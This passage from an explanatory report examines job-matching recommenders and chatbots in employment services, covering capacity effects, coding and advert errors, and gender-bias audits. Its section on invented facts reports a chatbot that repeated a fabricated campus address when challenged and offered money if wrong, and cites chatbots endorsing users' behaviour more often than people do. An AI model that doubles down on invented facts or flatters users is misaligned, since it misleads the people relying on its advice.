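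Random lists spread people evenly across vacancies but are useless as advice. A compromise is to draw ten vacancies at random from each person's top 100. On the Paris figures, the list would include the job the person actually got for about 6% of people (a tenth of 61.6%). That is far better than a random list but much worse than any version of optimal transport.

Training the model to spread its recommendations evenly across vacancies may reduce match quality less than rearranging its results afterwards. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) did this with optimal transport and tested it on data from the Flemish employment service and the job board CareerBuilder. *JoLA* (Nathan, Bied and colleagues, 2025) later compared ReCon with its own method on a larger CareerBuilder dataset of about 42,000 jobseekers and 41,000 vacancies. After ordinary training, 31% of vacancies appeared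 on at least eight people's top-ten lists, and 60% of the jobseekers tested had a job they had applied for in their top ten. ReCon raised the share of vacancies to 49% and left the share of jobseekers unchanged. The method that spread vacancies furthest reached 64% of vacancies, but only 55% of jobseekers had a job they had applied for in their top ten.

Employment services may not get that first improvement without a trade-off. The CareerBuilder data leave out people and vacancies with few applications, and Nathan and colleagues note that far more vacancies go unnoticed in employment services' own data. They also suggest that employers who get no applicants may stop advertising, so spreading jobseekers more evenly across vacancies could bring in more vacancies over time.

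All these methods sometimes leave a person's best vacancy off their list because other people need it too. An adviser who sees a client's list should know that a missing vacancy may still suit the client very well.

### A test with single shifts in Japan

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this that was tried in early 2026 on the live service of Timee, Japan's largest platform for spot work. People use Timee to take single shifts of between an hour and a day, and the first person to apply gets the shift. Workers save the jobs they like, and the app notifies them when the firm posts a new shift.

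Timee's recommender showed each worker the 16 jobs they were most likely to save. Popular jobs filled the lists even when the firms offering them rarely posted shifts. The new system gives each job a priority score that rises when the firm posts shifts, rises further when shifts go unfilled, and falls as the app shows the job to more people. Jobs with low scores drop out as the system fills each worker's list.

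The researchers first compared designs in a simulation based on data from Hokkaido. Under the old system, 57.6% of workers looking for a shift found one in each round. A fixed cap of 25 recommendations per job raised this to 64.2%, and the new system raised it to 70.0%. The new system spread recommendations less evenly than the old one, showing active jobs about 36 times per round and inactive ones about three times. An even spread is best in the example with 200 identical vacancies, but in a real market it is better to send people where employers still need them.

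Timee then switched one prefecture, Aomori, to the new system from 12 January to 11 February 2026, while neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. The choice between the two was random. Aomori gained about nine filled shifts a day compared with Iwate. The company kept the normal daily number confidential, so it is hard to say how large this gain is. The share of posted shifts that were filled, already about 85%, didn't change.

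Spreading recommendations more evenly across jobs did not visibly reduce their quality here. Workers were slightly more likely to save a job the new system showed them, even though the old system specifically aimed to show jobs they would save. The researchers' data suggest this was mainly because the old system kept showing people the same jobs.

With only two prefectures compared, anything else that changed in Aomori that month could have produced the gain. Employers don't select applicants for spot work, so the result may not apply to ordinary vacancies, where a service also has to weigh an applicant's chance of being chosen.

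### Why a small pilot can mislead

Suppose a tool is good at finding vacancies that nobody else has noticed, and a town has 20 of them. In a pilot, 50 jobseekers each apply for one at random, and about 18 of them, more than a third, get jobs. The service then gives the tool to 1,000 jobseekers. There are still only 20 vacancies, so at most 2% of users can get one. The pilot's success rate was accurate for 50 users but doesn't predict the rate for 1,000.

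In the Danish areas where a low share of jobseekers got advice, people who saw alternative occupations earned about €1,700 more over the year. An agency with only that result might expect advising all 92,098 recipients to raise their total earnings by about €157 million, but the areas with the most advice showed no gain.

Randomly choosing which jobseekers in a town get the tool can still give a misleading estimate of its effect. The tool looks better than it is if its users take jobs that the comparison group would have got, and worse if the comparison group also gains, as it seems to have done in Denmark.

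An agency can measure how a tool's effects change as more jobseekers use it by giving it to different shares of jobseekers in different areas, for example a quarter in some, half in others and nearly everyone in the rest. It then compares people with and without the tool at each share, and compares people without it across areas with different shares. This requires many areas because local job markets also differ for other reasons. Even in Denmark, with 98 municipalities, the estimates for areas with low shares were imprecise.

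## What mistakes do matching tools make?

Even a well-designed recommender can suggest a job that no longer exists or leave out one that would have suited the jobseeker. The cause may be the jobseeker's record, the advert, the model's training data, or text that a language model made up. An adviser or jobseeker can quickly spot some of these mistakes, but others can't be seen on the screen.

### Errors in the jobseeker's record

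Records go out of date. A person moves house, loses a driving licence or decides after six months to accept lower pay, and the record still shows what they entered when they registered. Other facts are never recorded. A shop assistant who has kept the accounts for her brother's café for years may not think to list this as a skill, so the tool will treat her as unqualified for bookkeeping jobs. Foreign qualifications also cause errors. If the form has no entry for a nursing diploma from abroad, the nurse may see no nursing vacancies. If the software treats the diploma as equal to a domestic one, the list will include jobs the nurse can't legally take until the authorities recognise it.

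The best measurements of matching errors cover the occupation codes that many tools assign to job titles. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* found nine possible occupations for "data analyst" in the official US list. In the administrative records it used for testing, each distinct job title had an average of 20.8 different codes.

*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that chose occupation codes with the help of the official coding manual. On 36,062 short job descriptions from a health study, the model chose the same detailed code as the human expert in 42.6% of cases, compared with 17.7% to 26.0% for three older tools. Experts at different centres agreed with each other in only 51% to 56% of cases, so two experts would also differ on many of the model's "errors". The model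 got the broadest grouping right in 70.7% of cases, so it still placed more than a quarter of people in the wrong part of the labour market.

The model correctly coded 95% of primary school teachers, 57% of shop salespeople and 2.3% of bookkeepers. It coded more than half of the bookkeepers as accounting clerks, a lower-skilled occupation, and a fifth as accountants. Under the French rule-based score, which gives occupation a third of the weight, a bookkeeper coded as an accountant would see accountancy jobs first and could be rejected for months without knowing why.

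This mistake is easy to catch because the code is one line in the record and the jobseeker can say whether it is right. The model's five best guesses included the expert's code 69.4% of the time, so a form that let the jobseeker choose from those five would probably do better than automatic coding. Describing tasks also helps, since the older tools used only job titles. With embeddings, however, neither the adviser nor the jobseeker has a code to check.

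### Errors in the vacancy

Job adverts must be coded too. Langezaal and colleagues cite a similar system that coded 58% of 36,000 adverts correctly. If errors in coding CVs and adverts were unrelated, both codes would be right for only about a quarter of pairs (0.426 × 0.58). A CV and an advert with the same wrong code would still match, however.

According to the French labour ministry's reply to Ferrer's 2023 parliamentary question, *Offres frauduleuses de Pôle Emploi*, employers registered 3.6 million vacancies in 2022 with Pôle emploi (now France Travail). They cancelled 2.9% of them, or about 104,000, because they no longer had the need or the budget. Until an employer reports the change, the advert looks like any other.

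Other adverts describe jobs that would be illegal. In *Contrôle de la qualité des offres d'emploi déposées à Pôle emploi*, another parliamentary question from 2023, the opposition MP Clouet says that ten minutes of searching turned up a warehouse job paying less than the minimum wage and a 36-month fixed-term contract, which is longer than the law allows. Clouet partly blames the automatic republishing of adverts from private job sites, which bypasses the conversation an adviser would once have had with the employer.

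Estimates of the share of unlawful adverts vary widely. In a 2021 study of 4,973 adverts, the agency found 94.8% lawful. Amiot, Abomangoli and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° II-AS47*, report that the CGT union judged 55% of 1,844 adverts misleading, illegal or fraudulent in 2024, and two in three of 900 adverts illegal in 2025, while the agency's estimate was 7%. The union's count is probably too high, because the ministry says the union treated poor adverts, such as those without a work schedule, as illegal. The agency's estimate is probably too low because, according to these MPs, it checks only the wording, never contacts the employer, and takes half its sample from adverts it published itself, although partner sites supply 80% of the total.

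Fraud can be harder to detect because the advert may be ordinary. In one scam the ministry describes, a fake recruiter "hired" applicants, sent them a cheque to buy equipment, and asked them to pay what was left into a particular account. The agency built a filter that looks for telltale words and spelling mistakes, and the ministry says the filter detected 99.6% of the adverts known to be involved. That figure can't include scams nobody has identified, and it doesn't show how many genuine adverts the filter stopped.

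A jobseeker can notice pay below the legal minimum, the same job listed three times, or a request to move money. But neither the jobseeker nor the adviser can tell from an advert that a "permanent" job will turn out to be a three-month contract. Applicants find that out later, so a service that asks them what happened can protect later applicants.

### LegO and its 82% accuracy

France Travail uses software called LegO to look for illegal content in adverts. JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, reports that LegO is 82% accurate and should cut the time staff spend checking and correcting adverts. But it has also created work, because staff have to correct rejected adverts by hand, deal with those LegO can't process, and regularly send its results to specialists. JILPT, citing a February 2024 article on a French technology site, reports that advisers spend more time helping the AI than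 helping jobseekers. That is very unlikely to be true of the average adviser, but it may be true of staff who handle adverts.

At 82% accuracy, LegO would judge 820 of 1,000 adverts correctly and 180 wrongly. The errors can be lawful adverts flagged or illegal ones let through, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many there are of each. That split depends heavily on how many of the adverts are illegal. The table assumes that LegO is right 82% of the time for both lawful and illegal adverts.

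| Illegal adverts per 1,000 | Illegal and caught | Illegal and missed | Lawful but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 (agency study, 2021) | 43 | 9 | 171 |
| 70 (agency's later estimate) | 57 | 13 | 167 |
| 550 (union count, 2024) | 451 | 99 | 81 |

On the agency's 2021 figure, four in five of the flagged adverts would be lawful. On the union's figure, only 15% would be.

LegO may not be equally accurate on illegal and lawful adverts, though. If 52 adverts in 1,000 are illegal, it would also score 82% if it caught all of them and flagged 180 lawful ones, or if it caught none and flagged 128 lawful ones. Software that never flagged anything would be right about 948 of the 1,000 and so would beat LegO. The 82% therefore probably comes from a test with far more illegal adverts than usual, or measures something else, such as the share of illegal adverts that LegO catches. To judge the tool, a service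 needs to know the share of illegal adverts it catches and the share of lawful adverts it flags.

If checking an advert takes five minutes, the 214 that LegO flags in the first row take about 18 hours, against 83 hours for all 1,000. This would save a lot of time for an office that used to check every advert, but add work for one that checked only a sample. The dedicated team that Clouet mentions checked about 5,000 adverts in a year, a tiny fraction of the total. Jobseekers may also not see a lawful advert while it waits for a check, and they have no way of knowing.

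### Training data that misleads

A model trained on hires learns only from recorded hires. VADORE's data for 2019 contained one hire for roughly every 16 spells of job search. Many of the other jobseekers must have found work in ways the data missed, such as through a friend, a commercial site or a direct approach to a firm. If small firms mostly hire by word of mouth, for example, the model will underestimate people's chances of being hired by them.

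An agency can lack data even on the results of its own introductions. JILPT describes a French system that lets advisers send a CV straight to an employer, including one that hasn't published a vacancy. Although 1.9 million jobseekers had agreed to this, advisers had sent only about 45,000 of the CVs, 0.8% of all those registered, and had no way of tracking what came of them. The agency therefore can't tell whether these introductions work well, and its software can't take the results into account.

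Past placements also reflect past advice. Suppose advisers sent 900 shop assistants to apply to shops, where 90 got jobs, and 100 to apply to hotels, where 15 did. The success rate was higher at hotels, 15% against 10%, but a model trained only on the hires has six times as many examples from shops and will tend to rank shops first. Its recommendations then produce more shop hires for the next round of training.

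Recording unsuccessful applications would correct the mistake in this example. It wouldn't help with jobs that nobody was ever sent to, which the tool can only learn about if it suggests them to some people at random. A jobseeker can't detect these mistakes from a list of suggestions, though an experienced adviser might wonder why hotels never appear on it.

### Invented facts and changing answers

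Language models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the address of a campus that doesn't exist. When challenged, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered ¥100,000 if it was wrong, according to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG. The user sued the developer and lost in January 2026. Sixth Tone, a news site, reports that the court requires users to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused real harm, so someone who travels to the wrong place or misses a deadline will often bear the loss.

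Tests on career questions are recent and don't yet show how often this happens. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Can AI Give Reliable Career Advice?* put 300 real questions from an online careers community to three models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fully complete answers to about 77% of them, which the organisation compared to a C grade. The test's "correctness" score measured whether an answer was well written and easy to follow, so a clear, thorough answer about a course that doesn't exist could have scored well.

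Salaries are easier to check. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate pay for 2,004 jobs in US government records. On average, the estimates were 11% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their counterparts. The official figures are standard rates for an occupation and area, and employers often pay more, so the gap between AI jobs and other jobs is stronger evidence of error than the general overestimate. The models had no web access, and an assistant that can look up current pay should do better.

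When asked for career recommendations, the same models included AI in 61% of their top-five lists. There is no correct percentage to compare this with, but a client who is told that AI work is the best option and shown an inflated salary for it has been misled about both. Forecasts of demand also need care, since *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found that a simple moving average was still competitive with language models for short-term predictions.

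Models can also give different answers to the same question. The closest measurement to job matching comes from politics. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports a test in which a model matched 6,022 people to a party twice and chose the same party both times for 85% of them. The totals for each party hardly changed, so a service that monitored only its totals would miss the roughly 900 people who got a different answer. Job lists would probably vary more, since there are thousands of occupations and only a few parties.

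Written advice seems more consistent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that five models answered 90% to 97% of 270 computer security questions consistently over ten attempts. But two highly rated answers could still recommend different settings. The equivalent in careers advice would be two good answers that give different entry requirements.

Asking a chatbot the same question in a new conversation is a useful check, because an invented detail may change. An answer that stays the same can still be wrong, and asking the chatbot to confirm it is a poor test. FE Week cites a Stanford study in which leading chatbots endorsed users' behaviour 50% more often than people did. Only an outside source, such as the college's website, can confirm whether a course exists. Wonkhe's *Three ways prospective students are using AI when applying to higher education* reports that 48%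 of British university applicants surveyed had used AI to explore their options, and 52% of those had used it to look up entry requirements. UCAS, the admissions service, reports that 73% of respondents recognise AI misinformation and then check official sources, though people can only report the misinformation they noticed.

### What a bad suggestion and a missed job cost

At the earlier made-up costs of €20 for an application and €10 for a rejection, the shop assistant loses €30 if she applies for a job she has no chance of getting. If the tool leaves out a hotel job that would make her €3,000 better off, and she had a 6% chance of getting it, she loses about €150 on average (0.06 × 3,000 − 20 − 0.94 × 10), as much as she would lose on five hopeless applications.

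If she is free to ignore suggestions, a bad one wastes only the time it takes to read, worth perhaps €1. A suggestion is then worth showing if it has at least about a one in 150 chance of being as good as the hotel job. If she has to apply for whatever the service suggests, each bad suggestion costs her €30, and the chance needs to be at least one in six. An adviser can therefore make a helpful list harmful by requiring people to apply for everything on it.

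Amiot and colleagues say that since 2018 the French employment agency has been able to strike people off its register more easily if they refuse two "reasonable" job offers. They add that illegal adverts delay applications, because people have to email or phone employers to check the details. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have suspended the rule on reasonable offers whenever more than 1% of the month's adverts were misleading or illegal. Even on the agency's own estimate of 7%, the rule would have been suspended every month. Depending on the rules, a vacancy on a recommender's list may count as an offer, but a formal referral from an adviser is much more likely to.

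Errors in people's records could also become more serious. In *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026), the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published a document that it says proves France Travail is developing generative AI to check on the more than six million people registered with it. If such a tool used a record with the wrong occupation code, someone could appear to be applying for unsuitable jobs, whereas previously the same error would only have given them a poor list of job matches.

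People complain about bad suggestions because they can see them. Frappé (2025), in *Pertinence des recommandations algorithmiques de France Travail*, asked the French government about press reports that its tools had suggested seasonal work to people with master's-level degrees. People don't complain about good vacancies they were never shown, so a developer who responds only to complaints will tend to narrow the list and miss more good jobs. An adviser can test for missing vacancies by searching by hand for two or three that would suit a client and checking whether the tool lists them. If it doesn't, the occupation code and the filters are the first things to check.

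## Do the tools treat some groups of jobseekers worse than others?

Yes, but the size of the gap depends on the tool. Job boards in China showed men and women with identical profiles nearly the same vacancies, whereas chatbots told people with men's names to ask for salaries up to $16,000 higher than those they suggested to people with women's names. Most audits compare men with women, and there is much less evidence on age, disability and origin.

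### How bias gets in

A model trained on past hires learns from employers' decisions, including unfair ones. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Fewer contacts lead to fewer hires, so a model trained on those hires would underestimate such applicants' chances. The data also reflect the jobs that men and women already do. In the roughly 900,000 CVs used in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), women outnumbered men by 3.7 to one in administrative and secretarial work, and men outnumbered women by almost six to one in automation and internet jobs.

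Clicks reflect people's habits. If women open more adverts for jobs close to home, a recommender like the Swedish one learns that these adverts go together and shows more of them to anyone who opens a few. People can only click on what they see, so the pattern can reinforce itself.

Stated preferences have a similar effect. If a mother enters a short maximum commute because the nursery closes at five, software that follows her instruction will show her fewer jobs, with lower pay if the better-paid ones are further away.

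Leaving gender out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because a program can infer it from other facts. In French research on VADORE, a program could guess jobseekers' gender with about 88% accuracy from their education, experience and search criteria. A career gap can likewise indicate motherhood or illness, and a postcode can indicate poverty or ethnic origin.

Language models learn associations from their training text. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) had a small model, Apertus-8B-Base, complete a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. Women's names often led to "nurse" and "teacher". The model favoured men's names over women's for "doctor" by 59% to 41%, but was almost even for "lawyer". Embeddings can contain the same associations, which *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) points out then affect every ranking built on those embeddings.

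### Three measures of fairness

Researchers use several measures, and a tool can pass one and fail another.

- Equal quality means that the tool is as good at finding suitable jobs for women as for men.
- Equal outcomes means that the jobs it recommends to women and men pay the same on average, or are of the same type.
- Equal treatment means that two people with the same profile get the same list, whatever their gender.

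Suppose 100 women and 100 men with equal qualifications register in a town where nearby jobs pay €1,900 a month and distant ones pay €2,200. Sixty of the women and 30 of the men ask for a nearby job, and the tool recommends one job to each person.

| Rule | Women whose job fits their request | Men whose job fits their request | Average pay, women | Average pay, men | Same request, same treatment? |
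|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every request | 100% | 100% | €2,020 | €2,110 | Yes |
| Give both groups 45 nearby jobs | 85% | 85% | €2,065 | €2,065 | No |
| Give everyone a distant job | 40% | 70% | €2,200 | €2,200 | Yes |
| Toss a coin for each person | 50% | 50% | €2,050 | €2,050 | Yes |

Following every request fails the equal-pay test. Giving both groups 45 nearby jobs equalises pay, but 15 of the 60 women who wanted a nearby job get a distant one, while every man who wanted a nearby job gets one. Giving everyone a distant job suits more men than women. Only the coin toss passes all three tests, but it gives half of the jobseekers a kind of job they did not want.

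The conflict arises because the men and women asked for different things. If the women like working near home, following their requests seems right. But if they asked for nearby jobs because they lack childcare, an adviser who helps them find it will raise their pay more than any change to the ranking.

### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

A clean way to test for equal treatment is to create pairs of jobseekers who differ only in gender. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, did this on China's four largest job boards, with data from 2020 and 2021. They made 2,240 fictitious profiles covering 35 kinds of job on each board, two age groups and four cities. The man and woman in each pair had the same education, experience and current wage, wanted the same kind of job, and logged in at the same time. Each profile applied to its top ten recommendations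 three times, two weeks apart.

For the man and the woman, 87.6% of the jobs on their lists were the same. Among the rest, the jobs that only the man saw paid 1.5% more and required 7.2% more experience than those only the woman saw. Averaged over the whole list, the pay gap was only 0.2%.

The wording of the adverts differed more. Adverts shown only to women were more likely to mention patience, carefulness, facial appearance, maternity leave and regular hours, while those shown only to men were more likely to mention leadership, night work, travel and company stock. Zhang and Kuhn used published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT's answers to score how gender-stereotyped each word was. By that score, the wording in women's lists was more stereotypically female by 0.07 standard deviations, which is also a small difference.

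The gaps existed as soon as the profiles went live, before anyone had clicked or applied, so the boards must have used the declared gender itself, which Chinese law allows. The lists diverged further as the profiles followed the recommendations. The share of jobs recommended to only one gender rose from 9.7% to 17.6%, and the gap in stereotypically female wording more than doubled, but the pay gap showed no clear trend.

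These results probably understate how far such tools can steer people. Each pair was searching within one narrow occupation, so the boards had little scope to recommend reception work to the woman and warehouse work to the man. The fictitious jobseekers were also well educated and no older than about 36.

### A French model trained on hires

Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, audited MUSE, a successor to VADORE that the French service was not using at the time. They trained and tested it on 285,992 hires from 2019 to mid-2022. Its inputs left out jobseekers' gender but included related facts, such as number of children.

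The table compares the top job recommended to women with the top job recommended to men. The second column covers only people with broadly comparable records and adjusts for their qualifications and what they had asked for.

| Top recommended job | Women compared with men | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −1.4 points |
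| Occupation where under 20% of jobseekers are women | −41 points | −3.3 points |
| Fit with the person's search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.011 |

Most of the pay gap therefore came from differences in what men and women had asked for and were qualified to do. By the usual measure of quality, the tool served women slightly better. The job they eventually got was among their top 20 recommendations in 36.6% of cases, against 33.3% for men. But its recommendations matched women's stated wishes slightly less well than men's, so which group it served better depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

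Bied and colleagues also compared the recommendations with the jobs people got. After similar adjustments, women's new jobs paid about 1.0% less than men's, while the jobs recommended to women paid about 0.5% less than those recommended to men. Women were 14 percentage points less likely than men to be hired in a male-dominated occupation, but only 6 points less likely to have one recommended. MUSE reproduced inequality without adding to it, which is a low standard if the hires it was trained on were partly unfair.

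The goal chosen for a list of recommended jobs also affects groups differently. When Alfonso Naya and colleagues compared VADORE with the rule-based score, the match with jobseekers' stated wishes fell most for women, experienced jobseekers and people who couldn't travel far. Hiring probability rose least for people who had been unemployed for longer.

### What language models advise

The largest recent test of chatbots as career advisers covers job offer negotiation. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) published their hypotheses in advance, then sent 80,000 queries to four models (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupation, and only first names and pronouns indicated gender. Each model suggested a target salary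 and ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, such as flexible hours.

All four models suggested higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, and averaged $5,820. The average depends on how the models are weighted, so the consistent direction of the gap is the more reliable finding. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended questions, which stated gender outright, the gap was $2,408.

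The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company stock and relocation help higher for men. In the open-ended round, 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement came in advice to men. The researchers asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The priorities the models gave men and women followed those stereotypes, with a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match.

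One defence of this advice is that it suits more women than men, because women on average care more about flexibility. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her wishes is still discrimination. They also cite research in which the difference in preferences shrank once people saw how much pay they would lose in the long term. The defence is weaker still for salary, since few people would choose less money for the same job. In any case, a chatbot could ask users what they want before ranking anything.

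The study doesn't show whether people follow the advice. It covers American professional jobs and names that Americans associate with White people, so the gaps could be larger or smaller for a shop assistant in Lyon.

Audits of suggested jobs have found less unequal treatment. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 CVs and made 12 versions of each, with the same work history but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases. Five models acted as recruiters, estimating a salary and listing ten suitable jobs for each version. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Every model estimated higher pay for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%, but men's job lists leaned only slightly more towards management. Differences by race varied more from model to model.

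Much of the salary gap came from wording. The women's versions used phrases like "people manager" and the men's used phrases like "technical lead", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers tested the phrases separately, the male-typed ones raised the salary estimate in all eight comparisons, while a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised it in four. An adviser who helps a client rewrite a CV can therefore affect the salary a language model estimates.

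*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5's job suggestions for 24 invented Italian graduates didn't differ significantly by gender. But the test was too small to detect any but large differences. It produced 36 answers for each gender, so if the model suggested a job to half of the men, it would have had to suggest it to nearly three quarters of the women for the difference to be statistically significant.

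A much larger study, described in the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), offers better reassurance. Across 30,384 evaluations of paired CVs, it found effects of gender and race close to zero, with small effects for some models and contexts. It also tested whether any gap was small enough to ignore, which is a stricter check than failing to find one.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an Indian audit, suggests why results differ so much. When asked to invent names for people in various occupations, models rarely gave women's names to orthopaedic surgeons but gave them to most obstetricians. When the models matched candidates to a clear job description, they showed little or no bias on average. Stereotypes probably matter most when a model has little other information, as when a jobseeker asks "what jobs would suit me?" and mentions little beyond age and gender.

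Using the same advert for everyone doesn't always prevent unequal treatment. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well job adverts fitted a search query, and its ratings of the same advert changed with the gender named in the query. Most of the changes were from "bad" to "fair".

A chatbot's suggestions also depend on the instructions its operator writes, which users normally don't see. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared a model given deliberately biased instructions with one given neutral instructions. In essays about people's careers, the model with biased instructions suggested a job typical of the person's gender 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the model with neutral instructions. However, the model with neutral instructions tended to describe everyone in terms associated with men.

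### The Austrian chatbot

The best-known complaint about a public service's own tool concerns the Berufsinfomat, the chatbot of Austria's employment service, the AMS. *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* (Previdelli, 2024) reported that the agency's head presented it as quick, automated guidance for people of all ages. Within days of its launch, users complained that it recommended science courses to men and humanities to women. The AMS acknowledged the problem and was working to reduce it, according to *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (OECD, 2024), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Later that year, in a magazine of the Swiss federal commission for women's issues, Prietl (2024) used the chatbot as an example of gender stereotypes.

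The criticism rested on users' own conversations, which are weak evidence because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the tool suggested computer science to 40% of people regardless of gender. If one man and one woman asked the same question, there would be a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) that only the man got that suggestion. If many users tried this, some would find striking examples even if the tool were fair.

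The complaint was still probably right, because tests of similar models from that period found the same thing. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) found consistent gender differences in ChatGPT's job recommendations across nationalities, although rewording the question could reverse the difference for a particular job. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70b, a 2024 model, assigned the job of software engineer to 44% of men and 10% of women. Newer results are better for job suggestions, but not clearly better for salaries and priorities.

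A proper test would be to send the Berufsinfomat the same question a few hundred times for each gender, before and after each change to the model or its instructions. This would take little time because, according to AMS, the tool answers in seconds.

### Are advisers any fairer?

Human advisers can also steer people by gender and origin, but they are harder to audit because a researcher can't ask an adviser 80,000 versions of one question. The closest equivalent is to send actors with matched life stories to real appointments, which is slow and costly. GesellschaftsReport BW (2025), an official German report, notes that AI can reproduce prejudice but can also make discriminatory patterns visible.

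IHS (2022), a research institute in Vienna, studied Austrian careers guidance with a questionnaire, observations and an experimental counselling session. Its report describes traditional ideas of gender as an obstacle for girls and women. This supports the view that young people encounter stereotypes long before they use a chatbot, but the report gives no figure to compare with the software's.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited how staff and software together select candidates at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. A member of staff turns the employer's requirements into keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so a check of these totals alone would have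 missed the disparity in the shortlists.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Women were as likely as men to make the shortlist for low-paid and part-time work, but less likely for other jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than men's, and women's were lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

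The audit can't show whether staff, software or differences between candidates caused this. It had no data on skills or experience, nobody recorded when staff used TalentClue's sex and age filters, and the agency had no access to the ranking method. The overall gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022 with no recorded attempt to reduce it, so an audit of a single year could have found a large gap or almost none.

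Comparing staff who use software with staff who don't is difficult even where the data exist. At Jobindex, a Danish job site, recruiters decide whether to look at the software's suggested candidates for each vacancy based partly on how hard the job seems to fill, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). The vacancies they handle with the software therefore differ from the others.

### Age, disability, origin and digital skills

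In Barcelona, people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force but were entirely missing from the agency's records. They may not have registered, staff may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Any of these would prevent the agency from checking whether it treats older people fairly.

Spanish candidates made the shortlist 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for candidates from other EU countries and 6.5% for those from outside the EU. Galdón-Clavell treats this only as a warning sign, because 14.5% of records lacked a country of origin and the audit couldn't account for language skills or unrecognised qualifications.

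Most of the evidence on disability concerns employers and older models. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it listed disability-related awards, although instructions to be fair reduced the effect. None of the 2026 audits of language models described above tested disability, so it is unclear whether newer models do better. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of field experiments which found that employers discriminate against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. A tool trained on hires would learn from those decisions too.

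Another 2024 study they cite found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. Migrants writing in a second language might also get less prestigious suggestions, but the study didn't test this.

Jobseekers with low digital skills may never use the tool, even where the service has moved its matching online. IHS's *KI und Geschlechterdifferenzen* (2026) reports a gap between men and women in Austria of about 4% in using AI and about 12% in knowing a lot about it. Digital tools can also widen access. For example, AMS says the Berufsinfomat can answer in more than 100 languages.

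Profiling systems, such as those in Austria and Sweden, raise the further question of who gets help at all, which a later section covers.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to delete gender from the data. This would have removed the initial gap between identical profiles on the Chinese boards, since they differed only in gender and a matching name. It would not have helped with MUSE, which never had data on gender.

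Bied and colleagues tried a stronger method, adversarial de-biasing. A second model is trained to predict each jobseeker's gender from the numbers that MUSE computes, and training penalises MUSE when the prediction is correct. The researchers varied the size of the penalty, and the table shows the results for jobseekers who had found work. The pay, hours and occupation rows compare women's recommended jobs with men's, without adjusting for what the jobseekers had asked for.

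| | No correction | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women whose actual job was in their top 20 | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Men whose actual job was in their top 20 | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Pay gap | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gap in weekly hours | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gap in male-dominated occupations | 24 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The weakest penalty removed most of each gap. For every 1,000 people who found work, about five fewer had their actual job in their top 20. With the strongest penalty, 16 fewer did, and the gaps barely narrowed any further, so a service would have little reason to choose it. Accuracy fell more for women than for men, even though the correction was partly meant to benefit women.

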